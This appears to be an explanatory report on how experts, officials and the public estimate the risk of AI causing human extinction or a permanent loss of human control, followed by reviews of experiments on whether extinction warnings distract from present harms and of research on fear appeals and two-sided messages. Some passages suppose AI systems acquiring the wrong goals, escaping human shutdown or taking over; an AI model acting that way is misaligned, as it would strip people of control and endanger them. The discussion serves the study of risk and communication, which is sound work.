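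The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes three camps. The most pessimistic answers, 60% to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group declined to give an estimate, saying that nobody knows enough. Surveys that require a percentage tend to miss this third group's view, because its members either skip the question or write down a number they don't believe in.

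### Why experts disagree

One source of disagreement is how fast AI might improve once it does AI research itself. If progress suddenly accelerated, developers would have less time to find and correct systems with the wrong goals. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. This may be because company staff see evidence that outsiders don't, or because people who expect explosive growth are keener to work where it might start, but 25 interviews can't show which.

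Professional forecasters divide over speed as well. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters who specialise in AI gave a median 20% chance that two years would soon bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. Their estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, so much of their doubt seems to be about whether AI will become that capable.

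In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts, forecasters and the public and later scores them, asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of the world's people. Bloomberg called the institute's polling the best attempt at prediction it knew of, in an article that appeared in Greek as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Bloomberg itself said AI would "probably not" kill everyone, but considered the odds worryingly high. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and it is unclear whether their skill carries over to human extinction, which nobody has a record of predicting correctly. The institute also asked about deaths rather than whether AI would take control.

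Experts may also disagree because some have studied the takeover argument closely and others have barely encountered it. The Harvard study gives a hint of how far apart such groups can be. Before a public event on AI risk, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on its version of the extinction question, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. But the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and the organisers asked more than two years later, added a condition that AI development continue "unimpeded", and offered ranges instead of a blank space. This kind of comparison also can't show whether familiarity raises people's estimates or worry leads them to study the argument. The same problem arises among AI researchers. Those who specialise in AI safety know the argument best, but many chose the specialism because they already found it convincing.

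### What company leaders and their researchers say

In September 2026 many people outside the field learned for the first time that AI researchers estimate the probability of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI systems' goals in line with human intentions, gave his estimate after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest. The table shows his estimate and several others, taken from Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

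| Person | Date of statement | Estimate | Outcome and deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly", no deadline | Axios |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Undated | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe, no deadline | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Financial Express |
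| Geoffrey Hinton, Turing Award winner | September 2026 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans within a decade | International Business Times |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | By October 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction, no deadline | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 (reported) | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
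| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | By 2025 | Under 0.01% | "Doom", undefined | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

These estimates can't be averaged. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include disasters that most people survive. Williams's 70% applies only if governments and companies do nothing, so his overall estimate might be much lower. Hubinger was speaking for himself, not Anthropic, and later said that the risk from today's models was low. Hinton added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

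Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined the company's board that month, gave no number but wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He was warning of takeover more than extinction, though he thought most people could die as a result. The 2025 list has him at 46%, but with no date or definition, so we can't tell whether he has become more worried.

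Several prominent estimates of AI risk are 10%, but they refer to different outcomes, so the shared figure isn't evidence of agreement. AI Impacts' median of 10% is for extinction or disempowerment at any time, while Hinton's 10% is for extinction within ten years. In a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance that AI would cause over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years, unless developers add safeguards. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presents this as a less alarming estimate than Hinton's, though it covers events far short of extinction, such as a single cyberattack costing more than $100 billion. Axios points out that inside an AI lab, 10% can simply be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

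Company insiders also have interests that may affect what they say about the risk. Employees who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet, and safety researchers would lose influence if everyone decided the danger was imaginary. Some people took Hubinger's post for marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. But he also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control, which is unlikely to reassure investors and gives legislators a reason to intervene.

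Sceptics have interests at stake too. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, and strict laws against dangerous AI would have cost Meta money. He argues that the greatest danger is a few companies controlling the AI through which people get their information. Other critics told TVW that talk of doomsday could produce rules that favour large companies over smaller ones. These motives don't show that anyone's estimate is wrong, but they are a reason to give anonymous surveys more weight than public statements. People also choose whether to publish an estimate, and someone who thinks the chance is 1% has little reason to do so.

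According to Portfolio, the heads of the leading AI laboratories expect much more progress than the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly.

### Local officials

Politicians are harder to survey than researchers, and the best data on them are old. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials of American counties, towns and townships. The first covered 524 officials in spring 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, and the second covered 504 others in May and June 2023. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that specialises in such surveys, drew the samples at random from its list of officials serving places with more than 1,000 residents. About 57% of the respondents were Republicans.

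The main results concern risks much more relevant to local government than AI takeover. Looking ahead to 2050, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 53% saw a threat to American democracy. About a quarter said they did not know how AI would affect the chance of war between great powers. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not.

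The officials became more pessimistic about AI between the two surveys. The share who expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who wanted the government to regulate it rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans, support for regulation rose from 43% to 68%. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out others. The pause letter appeared before the second survey began, and the Center for AI Safety's statement appeared while it was under way, so some officials had heard warnings of extinction by the time they answered. Most officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

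Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of American policymakers' views on AI, a survey of 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving cars and automated surgery. There is even less evidence on national legislators, their staff and civil servants, and it consists mainly of what a few politicians say and do in public. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for fellow senators. President Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation, and lets companies volunteer their models for intelligence agencies to inspect before release. We can't tell from these actions how likely either man thinks a takeover is, since a president could think one fairly likely and still be more afraid of falling behind China.

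### Experts and the public compared

The public appears to be more pessimistic than researchers about the chance of extinction. In Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey, the public's median estimate was 15%, three times the median that researchers gave in AI Impacts' survey a few months later. The researchers' question had no deadline and also included disempowerment, both of which should have led to higher answers. However, the two surveys had different designs, and the public's most common answer was far below its median. A study of American voters and AI experts, cited by Hatz and colleagues, also found that voters considered AI's risks to society both more likely and more damaging than the experts did.

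The public fears AI more than experts do but expects it to be less capable. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. The two views are compatible, since even a mediocre system can do a lot of damage if misused. But they suggest that the public's fear rests on something other than the experts' argument that AI could take over, which depends on AI becoming extremely capable.

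Experts also expect more benefit from AI than the public does. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate short descriptions of possible futures, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 descriptions. On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a scenario was good or bad. These averages cover many subjects, most of which have little to do with takeover, so the experts could still be more worried than the public about a particular scenario. In Pew's 2025 survey, 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect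 on the country over the next twenty years.

Experts and the public are closer on policy than these figures suggest. Both favoured regulation in the study of voters and experts, and 72% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 wanted more research on AI safety. Those researchers were evenly split on which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, although support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% since 2023. The American public seems keener on slowing down. In an AI Policy Institute survey cited by NDTV, 83% wanted to regulate AI or slow its development, but a researcher who wanted both strict safety rules and faster progress would also have counted towards that figure.

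## What does reading about catastrophic AI do to people's beliefs?

Some critics of the AI industry think that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms AI already causes or may soon cause, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis.

The journal Nature criticised doomsday talk about AI in a June 2023 editorial, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editors' view that such talk encouraged countries to race for powerful AI, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens calls for regulation. The editors also thought it let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

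Alex Hanna, a researcher who studies the labour behind AI systems, and the linguist Emily Bender go further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination and software that cheats workers of their wages, and call the threat to humanity imaginary. They argue that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention" towards that threat. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Within the industry, Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also said that current problems deserved attention.

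Swoboda and colleagues doubt the causal steps in the argument. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future dangers. One of the colleagues, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he isn't a neutral judge. In *Nature and the Machines*, a reply to the editorial, Price and Connelly (2023) called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Both have held senior posts at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

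Even if warnings distract people, that might not be a reason to stop giving them. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at one in ten would want to move some attention towards it, while Hanna and Bender, who think the danger is a fantasy, would object to giving it any. Evidence can show whether warnings distract people, but it can't settle that disagreement.

### Five headlines

The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In 2024 they ran three framing experiments with 10,800 participants from Prolific, the online pool that Rethink Priorities also used. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. They balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and nobody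 took part twice.

Each experiment randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

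Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The June experiment included all three questions. Before collecting the data for each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their predictions, 69 in total.

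The June participants thought AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing immediate harms, and they thought a catastrophe was less likely. But they rated the impact of the two about the same, which is surprising because the end of humanity would be far worse than biased hiring. Perhaps they rated immediate harms so high that a ten-point scale left little room above them, or perhaps they judged each outcome against others of its kind.

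The table lists the effects of seeing the existential headlines, compared with seeing no headlines. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. A value of 0.00 means less than 0.005. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of predictions Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
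|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
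| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Two hypothetical groups of 100 people illustrate the size of a 0.28 difference. In the group that sees no headlines, 20 people rate AI's capability for catastrophe at 1, 25 at 2, 25 at 3, 20 at 4 and 10 at 5, for an average of 2.75. In the group that reads the existential headlines, 13 choose 1 and 17 choose 5, while the numbers choosing 2, 3 and 4 are the same, for an average of 3.03. The share choosing 4 or 5 is 37% in the second group, compared with 30% in the first.

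Seven readers might have jumped from 1 to 5, or 28 might each have moved up one step, seven from each of the four lower ratings. Both would give the same totals. The experiment can't distinguish a few people becoming much more worried from many becoming slightly more worried, because Hoes and Gilardi compared different people instead of asking the same people before and after. Either way, at least 72 of the 100 readers gave the answer they would have given anyway.

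The June result on the ten-point scale shows why the number of tests matters. Its p-value of 0.04 looks respectable on its own, but Hoes and Gilardi tested 24 predictions in June. If all 24 effects were really zero, we should still expect about one (24 × 0.04 = 0.96) to have a p-value of 0.04 or lower. So if four of them do, about one of the four may be a fluke (0.96 ÷ 4 = 0.24). A common correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works this way and gives almost exactly the 0.25 that Hoes and Gilardi report. Anyone who accepts this result and all the stronger ones should expect up to a quarter of them to be false alarms.

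When the same question used a five-point scale, the effect was still clearly significant after the correction in both February and June. So existential headlines probably do make people think AI is more capable of catastrophe, though the effect is small and its size somewhat uncertain.

### Did the headlines distract anyone?

In February, people who had just read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. If the distraction hypothesis were right, they should have cared less about those harms. The increases in June were smaller, and after correction they could easily be due to chance.

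The fall of 0.42 in May is the awkward result. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just over the 0.05 that many researchers use as a cut-off, and a difference of 0.001 is a poor reason to ignore it. The fall isn't huge, at about 5% of the scale's range (the 0.28 rise was 7% of its scale), but it is what the hypothesis predicts.

Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question in June and got a rise of 0.11. Their figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29 either way, so a drop as large as May's is hard to reconcile with the June data, though a drop of 0.1 would fit. Half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the results may differ because British readers react differently. The May readers also rated the likelihood of immediate harms 0.36 points higher, which would be surprising if the reading had distracted them from those harms, although this rise may well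 be chance.

The experiments found no consistent sign of distraction, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Ratings may also miss what the critics fear, because a person can rate both dangers eight out of ten but campaign about only one of them. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks, and gave some the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those tasks are closer to a real choice, but the paper's main analysis uses the ratings.

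Nature's editors, like Hanna and Bender, were more worried about regulators than about newspaper readers. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so one cause can displace another there even if no individual cares any less about the displaced one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulation are diverted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

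Institutions' actions in 2023 give mixed evidence on whether extinction warnings drew attention away from AI's present harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. Nobody knows how much the league would have received without the extinction warnings.

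When the Zurich paper came out, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent proponent of the distraction argument, said he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the fear about public policy hadn't come true either, because people working on existential risk and people working on immediate harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were unwilling to cooperate.

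### Articles, videos and a talk

Warnings longer than five headlines have produced larger shifts, though in weaker studies. The Existential Risk Observatory showed 500 American and Dutch people one article or video each, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears, and asked them before and after how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to *Paper Summary* (2023), an online account by the study's author, Alexia Georgiadis, and others. Videos raised the estimates more than articles did.

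That study had no control group. Participants answered the same numerical question before and after watching a frightening video, so they could easily guess what the researcher hoped to find. The Observatory exists to raise awareness of such risks, so it also has a reason to welcome a large effect.

The Harvard event from the previous section has similar problems. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered a moderator's questions and counterarguments for another 35. Soares and the moderator also wrote the study of the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the mean estimate of existential risk started very high and rose by about 6 points to 56.9%. People also became more confident in their estimates.

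People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates more often than self-described experts did. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar result for AI experts who read articles on AI safety. Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Experts may already have heard the arguments and made up their minds. If so, a given warning will affect the public less as more people hear it.

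No direct replication of the Zurich experiments seems to have appeared yet. In the closest study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Between January and May 2026, they asked Americans about AI before and after a reading session. Most participants read neutral explanatory articles, with or without phrases about how AI systems "think", and the phrasing made little or no difference to their views.

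Hou and colleagues gave another group excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI, to check that a single session could change opinions at all. The 97 people in this group whose answers they kept changed their views substantially. One survey question was whether humans might one day be unable to turn off advanced AI, which is much closer to takeover than most poll questions are. But the excerpts covered several kinds of harm, so we can't tell whether the passages about catastrophe caused the change.

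### Beliefs move further than support for regulation

Hou and colleagues expected the alarming articles to work partly because of an earlier experiment, run on a large American online panel in May 2024. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Everyone else also read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks for jobs, health care, public safety and education. The article on risks made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative on a seven-point scale, twice the size of the 0.40-point improvement from the article on benefits.

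The risk article also increased support for federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points. The benefits article had no significant effect on that support. Readers of the risk article also became less confident that science solves problems without creating new ones, which campaigners might not want.

These effects may be somewhat too large or too small, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The control group had no article, so it kept its impatient members, who may think differently about AI. The risk article was also mostly about familiar problems, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write well, so the study doesn't show what a warning about takeover would do. An older American survey experiment included the end of humanity in a one-sentence warning with a picture. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who saw a warning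 and 58% among those who saw no message.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) also found that beliefs moved further than support for regulation. They gave each of 2,142 Americans either a paragraph on how AI could reduce energy use in buildings, a paragraph on how AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries, or nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the hopeful paragraph raised people's expectations of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and the gloomy one lowered them by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies rose by only 5.4 points after the gloomy paragraph and fell by 4.2 after the hopeful one.

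Brodeur and colleagues state in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence is thin. Support fell by 4.2 points, with a p-value of 0.069 from a one-sided test, which counts only chance results in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.14. The researchers attributed half of the positive messages to a scientific study and half to a news article. Only the news version passed the usual 0.05 threshold, with a fall of 6.0 points and a one-sided p-value of 0.034.

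The mock article on risks shifted beliefs by 13% of the full length of the scale and support for regulation by 3.5%. The gloomy paragraph about electricity shifted beliefs by 15% and support for regulation by 3%. Beliefs may have shifted more partly because the belief questions come close to asking people to repeat what they have just read. Views on regulation also depend on things other than what people read about AI, such as how much they trust the government. People in the environmental experiment also favoured stricter rules before reading anything, which left less room for an increase.

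Brodeur and colleagues also found that one worry about AI can increase others rather than distract from them. The gloomy paragraph was only about energy and emissions, yet its readers became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. People seem to have an overall feeling about AI that any bad news makes worse. The February result in Zurich, where headlines about extinction also raised ratings of immediate harms, fits this explanation.

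### One reading, measured minutes later

All of these studies measured opinions in the same session as the reading or the talk. The summary of Georgiadis's study cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. If half of the 0.28 lasted, that would be equivalent to 14 in 100 readers moving up one step on the scale. This is a guess, because nobody has followed up with the Zurich participants.

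In real life people also encounter warnings more than once. The effects might add up, or people might get used to the warnings and stop reacting. Hou and colleagues raise the possibility that effects too small to detect in one session could still matter over months of reading. By 2024 many participants in the control groups must have heard that AI might end humanity, from films if not from the news. The Zurich experiments therefore measured the effect of reading five more headlines, not the effect of all the warnings since 2014. If talk of extinction had already distracted people from immediate harms, it would have distracted the control group too, and the comparison would have missed it.

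The participants were also paying unusually close attention. Hou and colleagues offered $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, tested people on each article and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. Four of the studies (Zurich's, Georgiadis's, Hou's and Brodeur's) recruited from Prolific, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they had drawn on four separate populations. Most of the texts gave only one side, and people may react differently when a warning comes with a discussion of AI's possible benefits.

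The Zurich fieldwork ended in June 2024, more than two years before warnings from company insiders reached a mass audience. A similar headline might now have more effect because readers have seen senior staff say the same thing under their own names, or less because they have read it so many times.

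## How do people respond when dangers and benefits are presented together?

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal reported how people in Britain reacted to four hopeful and four fearful stories about AI. The market research firm GfK surveyed 1,078 members of its online panel for the BBC, where Coughlan worked. Each hope has a matching fear. For example, machines that do our chores may also make us superfluous.

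The 85% of respondents who had heard of AI rated each story from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and rated its likelihood on a similar scale. In the table, "concerned" and "unlikely" mean ratings of 1 to 3, and "excited" and "likely" mean ratings of 8 to 10. The table omits ratings of 4 to 7. It lists each fear directly below its matching hope.

| Story | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
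|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope: AI makes daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Fear: we rely on machines too much, and they replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Hope: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Fear: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Hope: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
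| Fear: we prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Hope: AI transforms medicine and we could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Fear: AI enhances our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

The story about computers becoming more powerful than us comes closest to describing a takeover. Almost twice as many people thought it likely as thought it unlikely, and very few were excited by it. The wording did not mention anyone coming to harm, so respondents must have inferred the danger themselves.

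People also saw dangers in the hopes. Only the hopes of an easier life and an endless one produced more excitement than concern, and for the endless life the difference could be due to chance. Nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited about the perfect friend, a story that Cave and colleagues had considered wholly positive. The researchers suspect that people recognise that a hope and its matching fear describe the same future, and react to that future however a researcher describes it.

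If they are right, adding AI's benefits to a warning might change little, because people think of the other side unprompted. The survey can't confirm this, because respondents saw the stories one at a time in random order, not as pairs, and "perfect friend" may simply sound creepy.

Many people already had both good and bad outcomes in mind. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. The most common view was that AI's overall effect could be good or bad, depending on what happens. The respondents came from online panels, which overrepresent city dwellers in Brazil, India and Nigeria, and the survey was done before ChatGPT was released.

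Some scholars want public discussion of AI to reflect both its dangers and its benefits. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 academics in the summer of 2020, all of whom thought that polarised stories about AI were unhelpful. One wanted people to remember that the same technology analyses both military drone video and hospital scans. The interviews did not test whether audiences respond better to stories that include both dangers and benefits.

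### Does admitting the other side weaken a warning?

A two-sided message presents the opposing arguments as well as its own. Suppose supporters of the licensing bill in our invented state write three versions of a leaflet. The first is one-sided and says only that companies can't reliably control the most powerful AI systems. The second adds that AI might cure diseases and that licences could delay the cures, but doesn't answer this objection. The third includes the objection and answers that the bill covers only a few very large systems and that a short delay is worth the safety.

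Researchers call the leaflet that answers the objection "refutational" and the one that leaves it unanswered "nonrefutational". In a 1999 meta-analysis, the communication researcher O'Keefe pooled the results of many experiments to compare both kinds with one-sided messages. On topics other than advertising, refutational messages were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided ones, while nonrefutational messages were less persuasive and no more credible. The audience's education and initial opinion seemed to make little difference. *Testing a model of message sidedness* reports an experiment in which the three types ranked in the same order, with consistent effects across 17 messages.

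In advertising experiments, admitting a weakness without answering it made a message more credible, but not more persuasive. Perhaps people expect sellers to hide a product's faults and are pleasantly surprised when one doesn't. This could be relevant to company leaders who warn about their own products, but the experiments were not about AI.

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of message design choices, covering 1,149 studies. They express the size of each choice's effect as a correlation, r, and the middle value was about 0.10. If 100 people read one leaflet, 100 read another, and half of the 200 end up supporting the bill, r is the difference between the two groups' support. An r of 0.10 then means 55% support in one group and 45% in the other.

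Across 107 comparisons with 20,111 people, the average r for two-sided messages against one-sided ones was practically zero. One reason is that this average combines two-sided messages that answer the objections with ones that don't, and O'Keefe had found that these have opposite effects. The results also vary a great deal. O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction interval, the range that should contain the effect in about 95% of similar new studies, runs from −0.28 to 0.27. In the leaflet example, the two-sided version could do anywhere from 28 points worse to 27 points better.

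A campaigner who mentions AI's benefits should therefore probably answer the objection those benefits raise, though this may not persuade people more than a plain warning would. But these studies all measure persuasion, which is a different aim from informing people. Experts disagree so widely about takeover that a reader who is less sure after reading the leaflet that leaves the objection unanswered may understand the subject better.

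### Threat, efficacy and avoidance

A fear appeal tries to change beliefs or behaviour by describing a threat. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises the best-known theory of how fear appeals work, the extended parallel process model. In this model, people first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they judge whether the recommended response works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

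Someone who learns that tetanus can kill, that a vaccine prevents it and that the clinic is open on Saturday has a reason to get vaccinated. In the model, this is called danger control because the person deals with the threat. Someone who hears about the disease but doesn't know of a vaccine they can afford can only deal with the fear, which is called fear control. They might avoid the subject, play down the risk or decide that the warning is exaggerated.

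Under this model, a warning about AI takeover is hard to make effective because people can't protect themselves individually, as they can by getting vaccinated against a disease. The usual remedies are laws and treaties, whose effectiveness is disputed. In the British survey, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Asked why, one respondent wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Others thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did, or that companies and politicians never listen. The model predicts that many people who feel this way will avoid a frightening message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to people directly about extinction won't build the public movement its authors want, and some campaigners add that people shut out reminders of death.

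The general evidence on fear appeals is more favourable than this suggests. *Appealing to fear* is a meta-analysis of 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, describes the effect of fear appeals as significant but small in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). The team found no evidence that the appeals backfired and left people worse off than a control group. The appeals worked better when they explained how to avoid the threat and when they asked for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, rather than a lasting change of habit.

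Albarracín also says that a fear appeal more than doubles the probability of change. This can be true even if most people don't change. If 3 people in 100 would have changed without the message and 7 in 100 change after it, the probability has more than doubled, but 93 people still haven't changed.

According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents of fear appeals argue that these messages set off defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Among health bodies, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

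O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures help show which part of a fear appeal makes it persuasive. Each row of the table compares two versions of a message.

| Difference between the versions | Comparisons | Average r | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger or weaker threat appeal | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Threat more or less severe | 55 | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.33 |
| Audience more or less vulnerable | 32 | 0.16 | −0.25 to 0.52 |
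| Remedy more or less effective | 24 | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.50 |
| Remedy easier or harder to carry out | 21 | 0.20 | −0.14 to 0.50 |

On average, making the remedy look better helped about twice as much as making the appeal more threatening, but the margins of error overlap. Every prediction interval also includes negative values, so the version that usually does better will sometimes do worse. The figures compare one persuasive message with another, so r can be zero even when both messages work well.

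Another meta-analysis, with 19,736 participants, supports only half of this. Fear appeals had more influence on behaviour and intentions when they said that the recommended response works, but telling people that they could carry it out made no difference. If that is also true of AI, a campaigner would do better to explain why a licensing law would reduce the risk than to assure voters that they can easily phone their representative.

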